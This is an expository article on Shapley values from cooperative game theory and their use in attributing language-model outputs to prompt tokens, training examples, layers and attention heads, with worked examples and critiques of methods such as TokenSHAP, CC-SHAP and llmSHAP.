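# Tokens, Training Data, Layers and Attention Heads as Players in Cooperative Games

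## Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a jointly produced result among the players who produced it. Its best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Economists have used it to divide costs and surpluses, and political scientists have used it to measure how much power each party holds in a parliament. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to models by treating whatever went into a prediction as the players and the prediction as the result to divide.

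A language model's correct answer to a question can be credited to the words of the prompt, the texts in the training data, or some part of the model itself. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research into these three branches and argues that they differ mostly in what they credit and much less in technique. Two kinds of model part matter here, whole layers and the attention heads inside them, so together with prompt words and training texts there are four kinds of player.

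A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every list and adds it, so each position in the text has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads, small units that bring information from other positions in the text to the current one. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities. These computations depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm works through a large collection of example texts and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

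In a token game, the players are pieces of the prompt. In a data game they are training examples, in a layer game they are layers, and in a head game they are attention heads. The same mathematics applies to all four. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists existing studies that apply the Shapley value to prompt tokens and to layers.

### The game and the formula

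A cooperative game is a pair (N, v), where N is a set of n players and the value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. A coalition is any subset of N, made up of the players who are present while the others are absent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on which employees S came to work. For a language model, v(S) might be the log-probability of the right answer when the prompt contains only the tokens in S. The term "player" comes from economics and does not imply wants or decisions here.

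Credit is measured from the value of the empty coalition, v(∅). Textbooks usually set this value to zero, which makes sense for a company with no workers, but a language model assigns some probability to every answer even when the prompt is empty. The amount to divide is therefore v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the value with all players present and the value with none.

When player *i* joins a coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the player's marginal contribution to S, and the whole difficulty of assigning credit is that it depends on S. A sentence that supplies a crucial fact contributes a lot to a prompt that lacks the fact and next to nothing to a prompt that already has it. Shapley's solution was to average:

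$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Imagine the players joining one at a time, in an order drawn at random from the n! possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*, because the players before *i* can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here "at random" means that every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, and that all coalitions of the same size are equally likely. Tossing a coin to decide whether each player joins would favour middling sizes and produce different numbers.

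Why this average and not some other? The usual defence rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Null player: a player whose marginal contribution is always zero gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

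Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. His paper, *A value for n-person games* (2009 in its online edition), counts three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and null player. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that it is surprising for the axioms to lead to marginal contributions, since little in the axioms suggests them.

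Serrano also regards additivity as the axiom with the least moral content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. It is still useful for language models. If v is a total log-probability over a hundred questions, one can compute the values for each question separately and add them. The axiom covers only sums, so values that divide a log-probability do not convert into values that divide a probability. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the same formula follows without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions.

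### Three players, six orders

In a game with three players, *a*, *b* and *c*, suppose the value is 1 if *a* is present together with *b* or *c* (or both), and 0 otherwise. For example, *a* could be the question in a prompt, and *b* and *c* two sentences that state the same necessary fact. The model answers correctly when it has the question and at least one of the sentences. The players can join in six orders, and in each order a single player raises the value from 0 to 1.

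| Order of joining | *a* adds | *b* adds | *c* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The question gets two thirds of the credit because it completes the answer whenever it comes second or last. Each sentence completes the answer in only one order, with the question first and that sentence second.

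Serrano's parliamentary examples work the same way and show that credit can be far out of proportion to size. In a 100-seat parliament that decides by simple majority, two parties hold 48 seats each and four hold one seat each. The Shapley value gives each large party 0.3 and each small party 0.1, a ratio of three to one, although the ratio of seats is 48 to one. The small parties get this much credit because a large party needs some of them to reach a majority without its rival.

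Two simpler measures compete with the Shapley value. The alone effect is the change when a player is the only one added to the reference, v({i}) − v(∅). The left-out effect is what the full coalition loses without the player, v(N) − v(N \ {i}). *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists both, next to the Shapley value, as alternative ways to summarise a feature's influence. In the three-player game they come out like this:

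| Measure | *a* | *b* | *c* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-out effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

No player achieves anything alone, so every player's alone effect is zero. The left-out effect gives all the credit to the question, because dropping either sentence leaves the other in place, even though dropping both loses the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe overlooking interactions as the general weakness of removing one thing at a time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

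The left-out effect is still the right measure for someone who wants to shorten the prompt by one sentence, and zero is the correct answer. It is a poor guide only for someone who deletes every sentence that scored zero.

### Dividends

What separates the three measures is how they treat value that players produce only together. The economist John Harsanyi gave this a name and a formula. The dividend d(S) of a coalition is its value minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets, starting from d(∅) = v(∅). Unrolled, the definition becomes an alternating sum:

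$$d(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

In the example, the single players have dividends of 0. The pairs {a, b} and {a, c} have dividends of 1, because each pair produces a correct answer that neither member produces alone, and {b, c} has a dividend of 0. The full set has a value of 1, but the dividends of its pairs already add up to 2, so d({a, b, c}) = 1 − 2 = −1. A negative dividend like this one indicates redundancy. Sentences b and c make the same contribution, so the pair dividends include it twice, and the dividend of −1 removes the duplicate.

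The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

For *a* this gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and for *b* it gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason in a few lines. The unanimity game for a non-empty coalition S has value 1 when all members of S are present and 0 otherwise. Outsiders are null players and get nothing. Members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|S|, or d(S)/|S| if the prize is d(S) instead of 1. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each non-empty coalition, with the dividends as prizes, plus the constant v(∅), which no one divides. By additivity, each player's payoff is the sum of its shares in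 these games. The argument also proves the 1953 theorem, because the axioms leave no choice at any step.

The two simpler measures can also be written in terms of dividends. The alone effect of *i* is d({i}), which ignores every joint product. The left-out effect is the sum of d(S) over all S containing *i*, undivided, so each member of a coalition gets credit for the whole joint product. If no coalition larger than a pair has a nonzero dividend, the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between the two. If no coalition larger than a single player has one, all three measures coincide.

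Equal splitting is also the step most open to objection. A question and a supporting sentence may both be indispensable, but it isn't obvious that each deserves half the credit. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe two wide families of alternatives. One splits the dividends using other weights, and the other averages over the orders with unequal probabilities, for instance to respect a known causal sequence. All of these rules still distribute the full amount. Il Idrissi and colleagues think that efficiency is the only axiom that explanations of models need, because it ties the credits to the quantity under study, and that the other axioms carry over from economics with little justification. Their case against requiring symmetry is strong, but it is weaker against the null-player axiom, which most readers of an attribution will take for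 granted.

### The choices that come before the axioms

A language model takes a text and returns probabilities, so defining a game with a value v(S) for each coalition S requires three choices. The first is what the players are, such as words or sentences. Merging several words into one player can also change the credit that the other players receive. The second is the absence rule, which determines what happens to a player outside the coalition. A researcher can delete the word, replace it with a neutral one, train a new model without the example, or skip the layer. The third is the quantity that v measures, such as accuracy on a test set or the probability of one particular answer.

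Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found a similar structure in 26 existing explanation methods. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. Many papers treat the absence rule as part of the value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026) do this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and call the value function, defined this way, "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

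Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, used a small example to show how much Shapley values depend on the absence rule. A moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. The example compares two models, one that recommends every man and one that recommends only men who lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, 10% are women who do not, and none are women who lift well. Merrick and Taly computed exact Shapley values for one applicant, a man who lifts well, under four absence rules that published methods use.

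| How an absent feature gets its value | Men only: male | Men only: lifter | Men who lift: male | Men who lift: lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From applicants who match on the present features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| From all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each absent feature separately, from all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values equally often | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

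In the top row, the men-only model ignores lifting, yet lifting receives half the credit. With both features absent, the average score is 0.9, the share of men in the population. Fixing "male" raises the score to 1, and so does fixing "good lifter", because every good lifter in this population is a man. The two features are therefore interchangeable in the game, and symmetry splits the 0.1 increase equally between them. A fairness auditor who read those numbers would conclude that the model relies equally on sex and strength, although it uses only sex.

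All the axioms still hold here, because they apply to v, and in this v lifting does make a difference. They guarantee nothing about the model *f* used to construct v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make this central to their critique in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They argue that there are so many ways to turn a model into a game, with such different results, that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one of them. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and the trained model used only three. The rule in the table's top row also gave credit to the seven unused features. In their extreme case, every value in a patient's record is unique in the data. Whichever feature joins first then identifies that patient's record and gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives all the features equal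 credit, whatever the model computes.

"Meaningless" is a little too strong. The theorem still determines how to divide v once v is chosen, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness result for one family of games, those that replace an absent feature with its value in a fixed baseline input. Their axioms constrain the model *f* directly, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero credit. But the baseline is still a free choice, and one that looks harmless can cause problems. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes a person's sex, with zero as the baseline for every feature. For the same man and an equivalent model, the credit for sex is 0 if the data encode men as 0, and −10 if they encode men as 1.

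Merrick and Taly treat the reference as part of the question instead of looking for a neutral one. In their example of a loan application rejected by a model, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each got a credit of 0.00 when measured against all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when measured against accepted applications only. An applicant who asks "why was I turned down when others were not?" needs the second set of numbers. It seems right to read any Shapley value, including those for language models, as an account of the difference between two specified situations.

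The choice of what v measures matters just as much. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.01 with neither of two words, 0.1 with either one and 1 with both. In probabilities, each word alone adds 0.09 and the pair has a dividend of 0.81, so most of the gain appears to come from interaction. In base-ten logarithms, the values are −2, −1, −1 and 0, so each word adds exactly 1 whether or not the other is present, and the pair's dividend is zero. Whether the words interact therefore depends on the scale, even though the model runs are identical. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude more generally that no division rule can correct a badly chosen value function.

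### Counting coalitions and sampling orders

Each player is either present or absent, so n players form 2^n coalitions, and the exact formula uses the value of every one. Three players form 8 coalitions, and twenty form about a million. A prompt of a hundred tokens has roughly 10^30, far more than any computer could evaluate. In the token, layer and head games, each coalition requires at least one run of the model. In the data game, each requires a new round of training, as Zhang and colleagues note, which makes even twenty players infeasible for a large model.

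The standard way around this is to draw random orders of the players, add the players to the reference one at a time in each order, and average the change in value when each player joins. One order requires n + 1 values, so a thousand orders of a hundred players take about 100,000 model runs. Within each order the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), since each step begins where the last one ended. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency exactly, even after one order, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

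The accuracy of an estimate from random orders depends on how much the player's marginal contribution varies between orders. If that contribution has a standard deviation of s, a 95% confidence interval from m orders extends about 1.96·s/√m to either side of the average. In the three-player game, *a* contributes 1 in two thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, so s is about 0.47. The interval extends about 0.09 to either side with a hundred orders and 0.009 with ten thousand, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many orders. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms that calculate or estimate Shapley values, including fast methods that use the structure of a particular type of model, but sampling random orders works for any game.

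An absence rule that draws replacement values at random adds a second source of error, which Merrick and Taly criticize existing methods for not reporting. In a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, a sample of 100 reference inputs gave the hour of the day a credit of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. The full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. Despite this small and precisely estimated average, the hour had the largest credit of any feature, in absolute size, in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction against some references and lowered it against others, so its credits cancelled out in the average.

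## Tokens and words of the prompt as players

To set up a token game, a researcher splits one prompt into tokens, words or sentences. For each coalition S, the researcher builds a version of the prompt in which only the members of S are present, runs the model on it and turns the output into a number, v(S).

There are three common ways to make a piece absent. Deletion can leave fluent text with a different meaning, as when "The film was not good" becomes "The film was good", and it shifts every later word to an earlier position. A placeholder such as an underscore keeps the gap visible but produces text that nobody would write. Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but prevents other positions from receiving information from the absent token. Masking requires access to the model's internals, while deletion and placeholders work through any chat service.

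### Turning an answer into a number

If the model has to answer with one letter, A or B, the score can be the log-odds of the two letters:

$$f(x)=\log\frac{p(A;x)}{p(B;x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, and p(A; x) and p(B; x) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters as its next token, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is the log-odds of A. It is 0 when both letters are equally likely, 2.2 when A has a probability of 0.9, and 6.9 when A has 0.999. A move from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the score, although the probability hardly changes. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, inserted up to 200 blank lines into a question for Google's model Gemma 4 31B. The probability of A never rose above one in a thousand, so the model looked stable, but its log-odds moved across a range of 5.19.

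The rescaling hides how likely the model is to answer with either letter. In Mohammadi's test prompts, the two letters together usually had nearly all the probability, but for one prompt and one model they had only 5%. In that case, the score describes a choice between two letters that the model would rarely begin its answer with.

For free-text answers, *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from the prompt, lets the model write a new answer and scores how similar it is to the answer to the full prompt. It turns each answer into a list of word frequencies in which rare words weigh more (a scheme called TF-IDF) and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The full prompt always scores 1, so a token's credit measures how much it helps to preserve the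 original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A misleading word that causes an error therefore gets positive credit. Counting words is also a crude way to compare meanings, since "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" are scored as nearly the same answer.

TokenSHAP's numbers are not quite Shapley values either. For each token, the method takes the average similarity of the sampled coalitions that contain it, subtracts the average of those that don't, and then rescales the results. This gives every coalition the same weight, whereas Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In the three-player game with a question and two redundant sentences, averaging over all eight coalitions gives the question 3/4 and each sentence 1/4, or 3/5 and 1/5 when rescaled to add up to 1. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the question and 1/6 for each sentence. TokenSHAP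 always includes the coalitions that lack exactly one token, and if the sample contains no others, it ranks the tokens in the same order as their left-out effects.

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words got less credit than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for a method that assigned importance at random. A random method should show no gap, so 0.017 roughly indicates the noise in the test, and TokenSHAP's lead is modest.

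A researcher who can read the model's probabilities can keep the original output and score each of its tokens by its probability under each coalition, instead of comparing texts. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) uses this approach to compare a model's answers with its explanations of them. Its measure, CC-SHAP, takes the Shapley values of the prompt tokens for each output token, divides each set of values by the sum of their absolute values, and averages the results over the output. This produces one profile for the answer and one for the explanation. The cosine between the two profiles is 1 if the same prompt tokens mattered in the same proportions for both.

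Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models, which are now old, on five tasks, and the cosines were low. They ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 when the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another and then explain the decision. The versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained for chat scored higher than the versions without that training. But a high score does not mean that a model is accurate. GPT-2 had the highest score on any of the three tasks in the paper's main results, 0.35, and its accuracy on that task was 49%, where guessing gives 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank call the measure one of self-consistency and say that neither it nor the earlier tests show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation behind the answer. Their estimates are also rough, because for a prompt of 50 tokens they sample 101 coalitions, about as many as two random orders contain.

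### When the same prompt gives different answers

Chat services usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same coalition can produce a different text, and a different v(S), on every run. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of Shapley's axioms still hold under this randomness. Efficiency, which requires the credits to add up to v(N) − v(∅), fails if the researcher runs the model afresh for every term in Shapley's formula. When the credits are added up, every coalition between the empty and the full one counts positively for its members and negatively for the players outside it, and these terms cancel only if v(S) is the same number each time.

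The remedy is to store the first output for each coalition and reuse it. This makes v an ordinary function again, so the credits add up. With ten pieces, it also cuts the number of model runs from 10,240 to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is.

They count symmetry and the null-player axiom as satisfied with or without stored outputs, but only conditional on the outputs actually drawn. A piece gets zero credit if adding it never changed the score in those outputs. With random outputs, that condition almost never holds. A word with no influence on the model's probabilities will still get some credit, because the outputs with and without it are separate draws. Storing outputs doesn't prevent this, since it fixes one draw for each coalition. Averaging several runs for each coalition reduces the spurious credit, and computing the score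 directly from the model's probabilities eliminates it.

Naudot and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer runs for longer prompts. It removes pieces only from within a window of neighbours and keeps the rest of the prompt. The window slides along the text, and each piece gets the average of its Shapley values over the windows that contain it. With ten pieces and a window of three, this takes 64 runs. However, the method does not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. In the earlier three-player game, with the question first, the two redundant sentences after it and a window of two, the question gets 1, the first sentence 1/4 and the second 1/2, although the sentences are interchangeable. In an experiment where GPT-4.1 mini had to name a disease from four to ten symptoms, the window method agreed with the full calculation more steadily than left-out effects did, but less steadily than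 stored outputs did.

### The word game

The most detailed token game so far concerns simulated customers. Market researchers show a language model two products, ask which one it prefers, and treat the answer as one a customer might have given. This makes sense only if the answer depends on the products. In March 2024, Mohammadi first circulated a method for checking whether it does, and the late-2026 version applies the method to four models with public parameters: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 27B, and Google's Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B.

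The main example is a choice between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The prompt ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B." Muse Glimmer gave flight A a probability of 0.438. When Mohammadi inserted four zero-width spaces, which are invisible on a screen, the probability rose to 0.531, making A the more likely answer instead of B. A fifth space lowered it to 0.500. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability for flight A from 0.915 to 0.593. Asking the original question many times would never reveal these shifts, because the probabilities change only when the text does.

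Such checks show that the answer changes, but not how much each part of the text contributes to it. To measure this, Mohammadi defines a game with 49 players. Each price or travel time is one player together with its unit, as in "5 hours", and the punctuation after it is a separate player. Every other word, with any attached punctuation, is a player, and so is every line break. Mohammadi replaces each absent word with an underscore and deletes absent line breaks and separate punctuation marks. The score is the log-odds of A. Mohammadi draws 1,000 random orders and adds the players one by one in each, which takes about 50,000 prompts.

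Mohammadi summarises the result with the attribute share, which is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the two prices and two travel times, divided by the same sum for all 49 players. Absolute values are necessary because credit toward A and credit toward B would otherwise cancel out.

For Muse Glimmer, the attribute share was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 12.4%. The other 45 pieces accounted for the rest, and "B." at the end of the instruction received the largest single credit. The table shows the four attribute values and the four other players with the largest credits. Positive numbers favour flight A.

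| Player | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." (instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" (label of flight B) | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" (instruction) | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
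| "A" (instruction) | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |

The example is typical of the model. Mohammadi built sixteen versions of the flight question from every combination of the two prices and two travel times, and did the same for hotels and smartphones. Across the flight questions, Muse Glimmer's median attribute share was 8.6%, while the instruction's median share was 40.1%. Gemma 4 31B had the highest median attribute share of the four models for flights, at 37.7%. The attribute values received less than half of the credit in every word game for all three products.

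Mohammadi concludes that Muse Glimmer's answer depends more on the instruction than on the flights. That is true of this game, but the game starts from a prompt of underscores that strongly favors A. The 49 Shapley values add up to about −3.4 and the full prompt has a score of −0.25, so the prompt of underscores must have a score of about 3.1, which means Muse Glimmer answers A with a probability of about 96%. The Shapley values divide up the change from that default to a nearly even choice. Adding "B." alone to the underscores is enough to make B the more likely answer, which explains why "B." receives so much credit. That credit has little to do with a preference between the flights.

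If all 49 players had equal credit, the four attribute values would hold 8.2%, so their 11.2% is somewhat above average. A model may still be able to use the prices when their share is low. In ten of the sixteen flight questions, one flight is better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models chose that flight in all ten, always with a probability above 0.9.

### Why removing a word can matter more than its credit

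Removing "2 hours" from the complete prompt changes the score by 2.31, six times the size of the phrase's Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because a travel time means little without something to compare it with. In a random order, "2 hours" comes after the other three attribute values only one time in four, and after those three and both flight labels only one time in six. Most of its marginal contributions therefore come from prompts in which no comparison is possible.

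Dividends give the same explanation, because the left-out effect counts a word's joint products in full and the Shapley value counts only the word's share. If the −2.31 came from a single joint product of six players (the four attribute values and the two labels), the share of "2 hours" would be −0.39. The measured value is −0.37. The two values are close partly by luck, because the real game has many more dividends, but we should expect a gap of about this size between the left-out effect and the Shapley value when a word has an effect only in combination with other players.

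The effect of the $350 price changes sign depending on which other words are present. In the complete prompt, the price pushes the answer toward flight A by 1.50, as a high price for flight B should. When the other words are replaced by underscores, it pushes slightly toward B. Its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who read only the Shapley values would conclude that the price of flight B didn't matter. Such disagreements are common. For Muse Glimmer, in the median flight question, a word's Shapley value and left-out effect had the same sign in only about 70% of cases.

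The left-out effect is the better guide to whether the prompt as written depends on a word. Computing the attribute share from the left-out effects of all 49 players gives the prices and travel times about a quarter instead of 11%. Mohammadi recommends reporting the Shapley value, the alone effect and the left-out effect side by side.

A description of the customer, placed before the question, can change the model's answer a lot and still receive little credit. The sentence "You are a consumer." lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability for the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a change of 2.1 in log-odds, but received 1% of the credit in the word game. It also changed how the credit was spread over the other words, raising the attribute share of the question itself from 21.2% to 33.5%.

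### Edits as players

In Mohammadi's other construction, the edit game, the players are changes to a complete prompt. The reference is the original question, and a coalition is that question with a particular set of changes applied. Every coalition is a question without blanks that a market researcher could have written. For the flight question, ten players change the wording or format. Four replace words, such as "Flight" with "Option" and "costs" with "is priced at", and six alter the layout or punctuation, for instance by putting both flights on one line. The eleventh player raises or lowers the price of flight A by $150, so the effects of wording can be compared with that of a substantive change. Eleven players form 2,048 coalitions, few enough to run every one, so the Shapley values are exact.

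For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than all the edits together in three quarters of the questions. Comparing the total for ten players with the credit for one favors the edits. For Muse Glimmer, the price change had a median size of 1.51, and no single edit had a median above 0.33. But none of the edits should have any effect, and a study that combined several could shift its result by as much as a real price increase.

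The edits also changed the effect of the price. Raising flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 with all ten edits in place. Putting the two flights on one line raised the score by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when it was added after the other nine. In the game with only the ten edits as players, this edit's Shapley value was −0.08, an average that matches neither of those effects.

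Mohammadi used the same edits to test a familiar sales trick, adding "only" before a price, and found that its effect depended on the rest of the wording. Writing "costs only $200" in the original question raised Muse Glimmer's probability for the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. The ten edits produce 1,024 wordings of the question, and adding "only" raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. It made no difference, for example, when "is priced at" replaced "costs" and nothing else changed. A researcher who tested a single wording could have reported any of the three results, and one who chose the wording after seeing the answers could have picked the result.

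Neither game can replace the other. A researcher can use the edit game to test whether a conclusion survives rewording and, if it doesn't, to find which edit is responsible. But a word that no edit changes, such as "Chicago", is not a player and gets no credit. The word game includes every word of one prompt, but its coalitions contain only the original words and blanks, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a synonym.

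Mohammadi shows with two invented models that the results can diverge completely. In one, the attribute value adds 1 to the score, and the surrounding text adds nothing unless someone rewords it, which raises the score by a large amount. The word game gives the attribute all the credit and does not detect the effect of rewording. In the other, rewording has no effect, but blanking out the text lowers the score to −9 whatever the attribute is. With the text in place, the score is 1 with the attribute and 0 without it. The word game gives the attribute 0.5 and the text 9.5, an attribute share of 5%, even though only the attribute can change the answer to a properly written question.

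Someone has to decide which rewordings preserve the prompt's meaning and so belong on the edit game's list. Mohammadi left out a change from "do you prefer" to "would you choose" because people could dispute whether the two mean the same thing. A longer list would change the Shapley values of the edits already on it.

### Masked prompts as unfamiliar text

The second invented model points to the main objection to the word game. Half of the prompt is missing on average across the steps of a random order. Few texts in a model's training data look like a travel question with 25 underscores in it, so the model must extrapolate, and its behaviour on such prompts may reveal little about how it handles normal ones. Mohammadi accepts this and describes a word's Shapley value as the prompt's dependence on that word under one stated replacement for missing words.

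Mohammadi repeated the sixteen flight games on Qwen 3.8 27B to find out how much the choice of replacement matters. The median attribute share was 19.1% with underscores and log-odds. It stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% across eight variants: one left absent words out, five replaced them with different draws of random tokens, and two kept the underscores but measured the probability of A or its logarithm.

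This is good evidence that the low share does not come from the underscore or the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence against the objection, because a prompt full of random tokens or missing half its words is also unfamiliar, so all the variants could share the same distortion. The check also covers only one model, Qwen, whose scores were the least exact of the four, with differences of up to 0.31 between technically equivalent ways of scoring a prompt. The share is also much less stable when Mohammadi merges words into larger players. The edit game addresses the objection better because it contains no damaged text, but it answers a different question.

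### Letting only some of the tokens play

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which take an image and a text together and sometimes ignore the image and answer from general knowledge. For example, a model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow. The players are the tokens of the question and groups of neighbouring patches of the image. Mohammadi made every word a player, including those of the instruction, but here the instruction and the markers that structure the chat stay in place in every coalition. Absent tokens remain in the input, but masking prevents the model from attending to them.

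The quantity to divide is also unusual. The model first answers from the text alone, which gives a probability distribution p_LM over the possible answers. With p_S for the distribution when only the players in S are present, the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{LM}\,\|\,p_\emptyset)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{LM}\,\|\,p_S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, 0.5 when all players are absent and 0.2 with the full question and image. The two divergences are 0.37 and 1.15, so the total credit to divide among the players is 0.37 − 1.15 = −0.78. The negative sign means that together the players moved the model's answer away from its text-only answer. A token with positive credit moved the answer closer to the text-only one.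 These calculations don't require knowing the correct answer.

The choice of players affects what can receive credit. One of the test sets, VLind-Bench-LP, shows images that contradict common sense and asks whether a statement about them is true. The prompt includes an instruction to forget common sense and follow the image. This instruction probably has a large influence on the answer, but only the words of the statement and the parts of the image are players. Since the instruction is present in every coalition, its effect is already in the reference and does not appear in the credits. In Mohammadi's game, the instruction received the largest share of Muse Glimmer's credit. Keeping it in every coalition would have removed its contribution from the total and also changed the other words' credits, because "A" and "B" would no longer be missing when the prices are added. Shares of credit from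 the two designs are therefore not comparable.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the credits into one score for each answer. They average the credit per question token and the credit per image player, then subtract a smoothed term that grows when the image moves the model away from its text-only answer. A high score means the model's answer stayed close to the one it would have given without the image. Across nine models and 7,578 answers on VLind-Bench-LP, accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to 15% in the highest-scoring tenth. The wrong answer had the higher score in 83.5% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

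Much of this relationship comes from the design of the test. The images contradict common sense, so the text-only answer is usually wrong. With only two answers to choose from, moving toward the text-only answer is therefore nearly the same as moving toward the error. On two sets of ordinary photographs, where common sense is often right, the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 63% and 64%. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues point out that a high score can be appropriate. A model asked which colour people associate with stop signs should rely on general knowledge.

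They also tried a value function that measures the pull away from the correct answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its scores separated right from wrong answers in 99% of pairs on VLind-Bench-LP, the same as the label-free version on that sample, and in 96% of pairs on a sample of ordinary photographs. These high figures are unsurprising, because the credits add up to the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, so the score contains most of the information about whether the model was right. The two games are more useful together. A token that pulls toward the text-only answer and away from the correct one is a sign of the bias under study, whereas a token that pulls toward both indicates that general knowledge was right.

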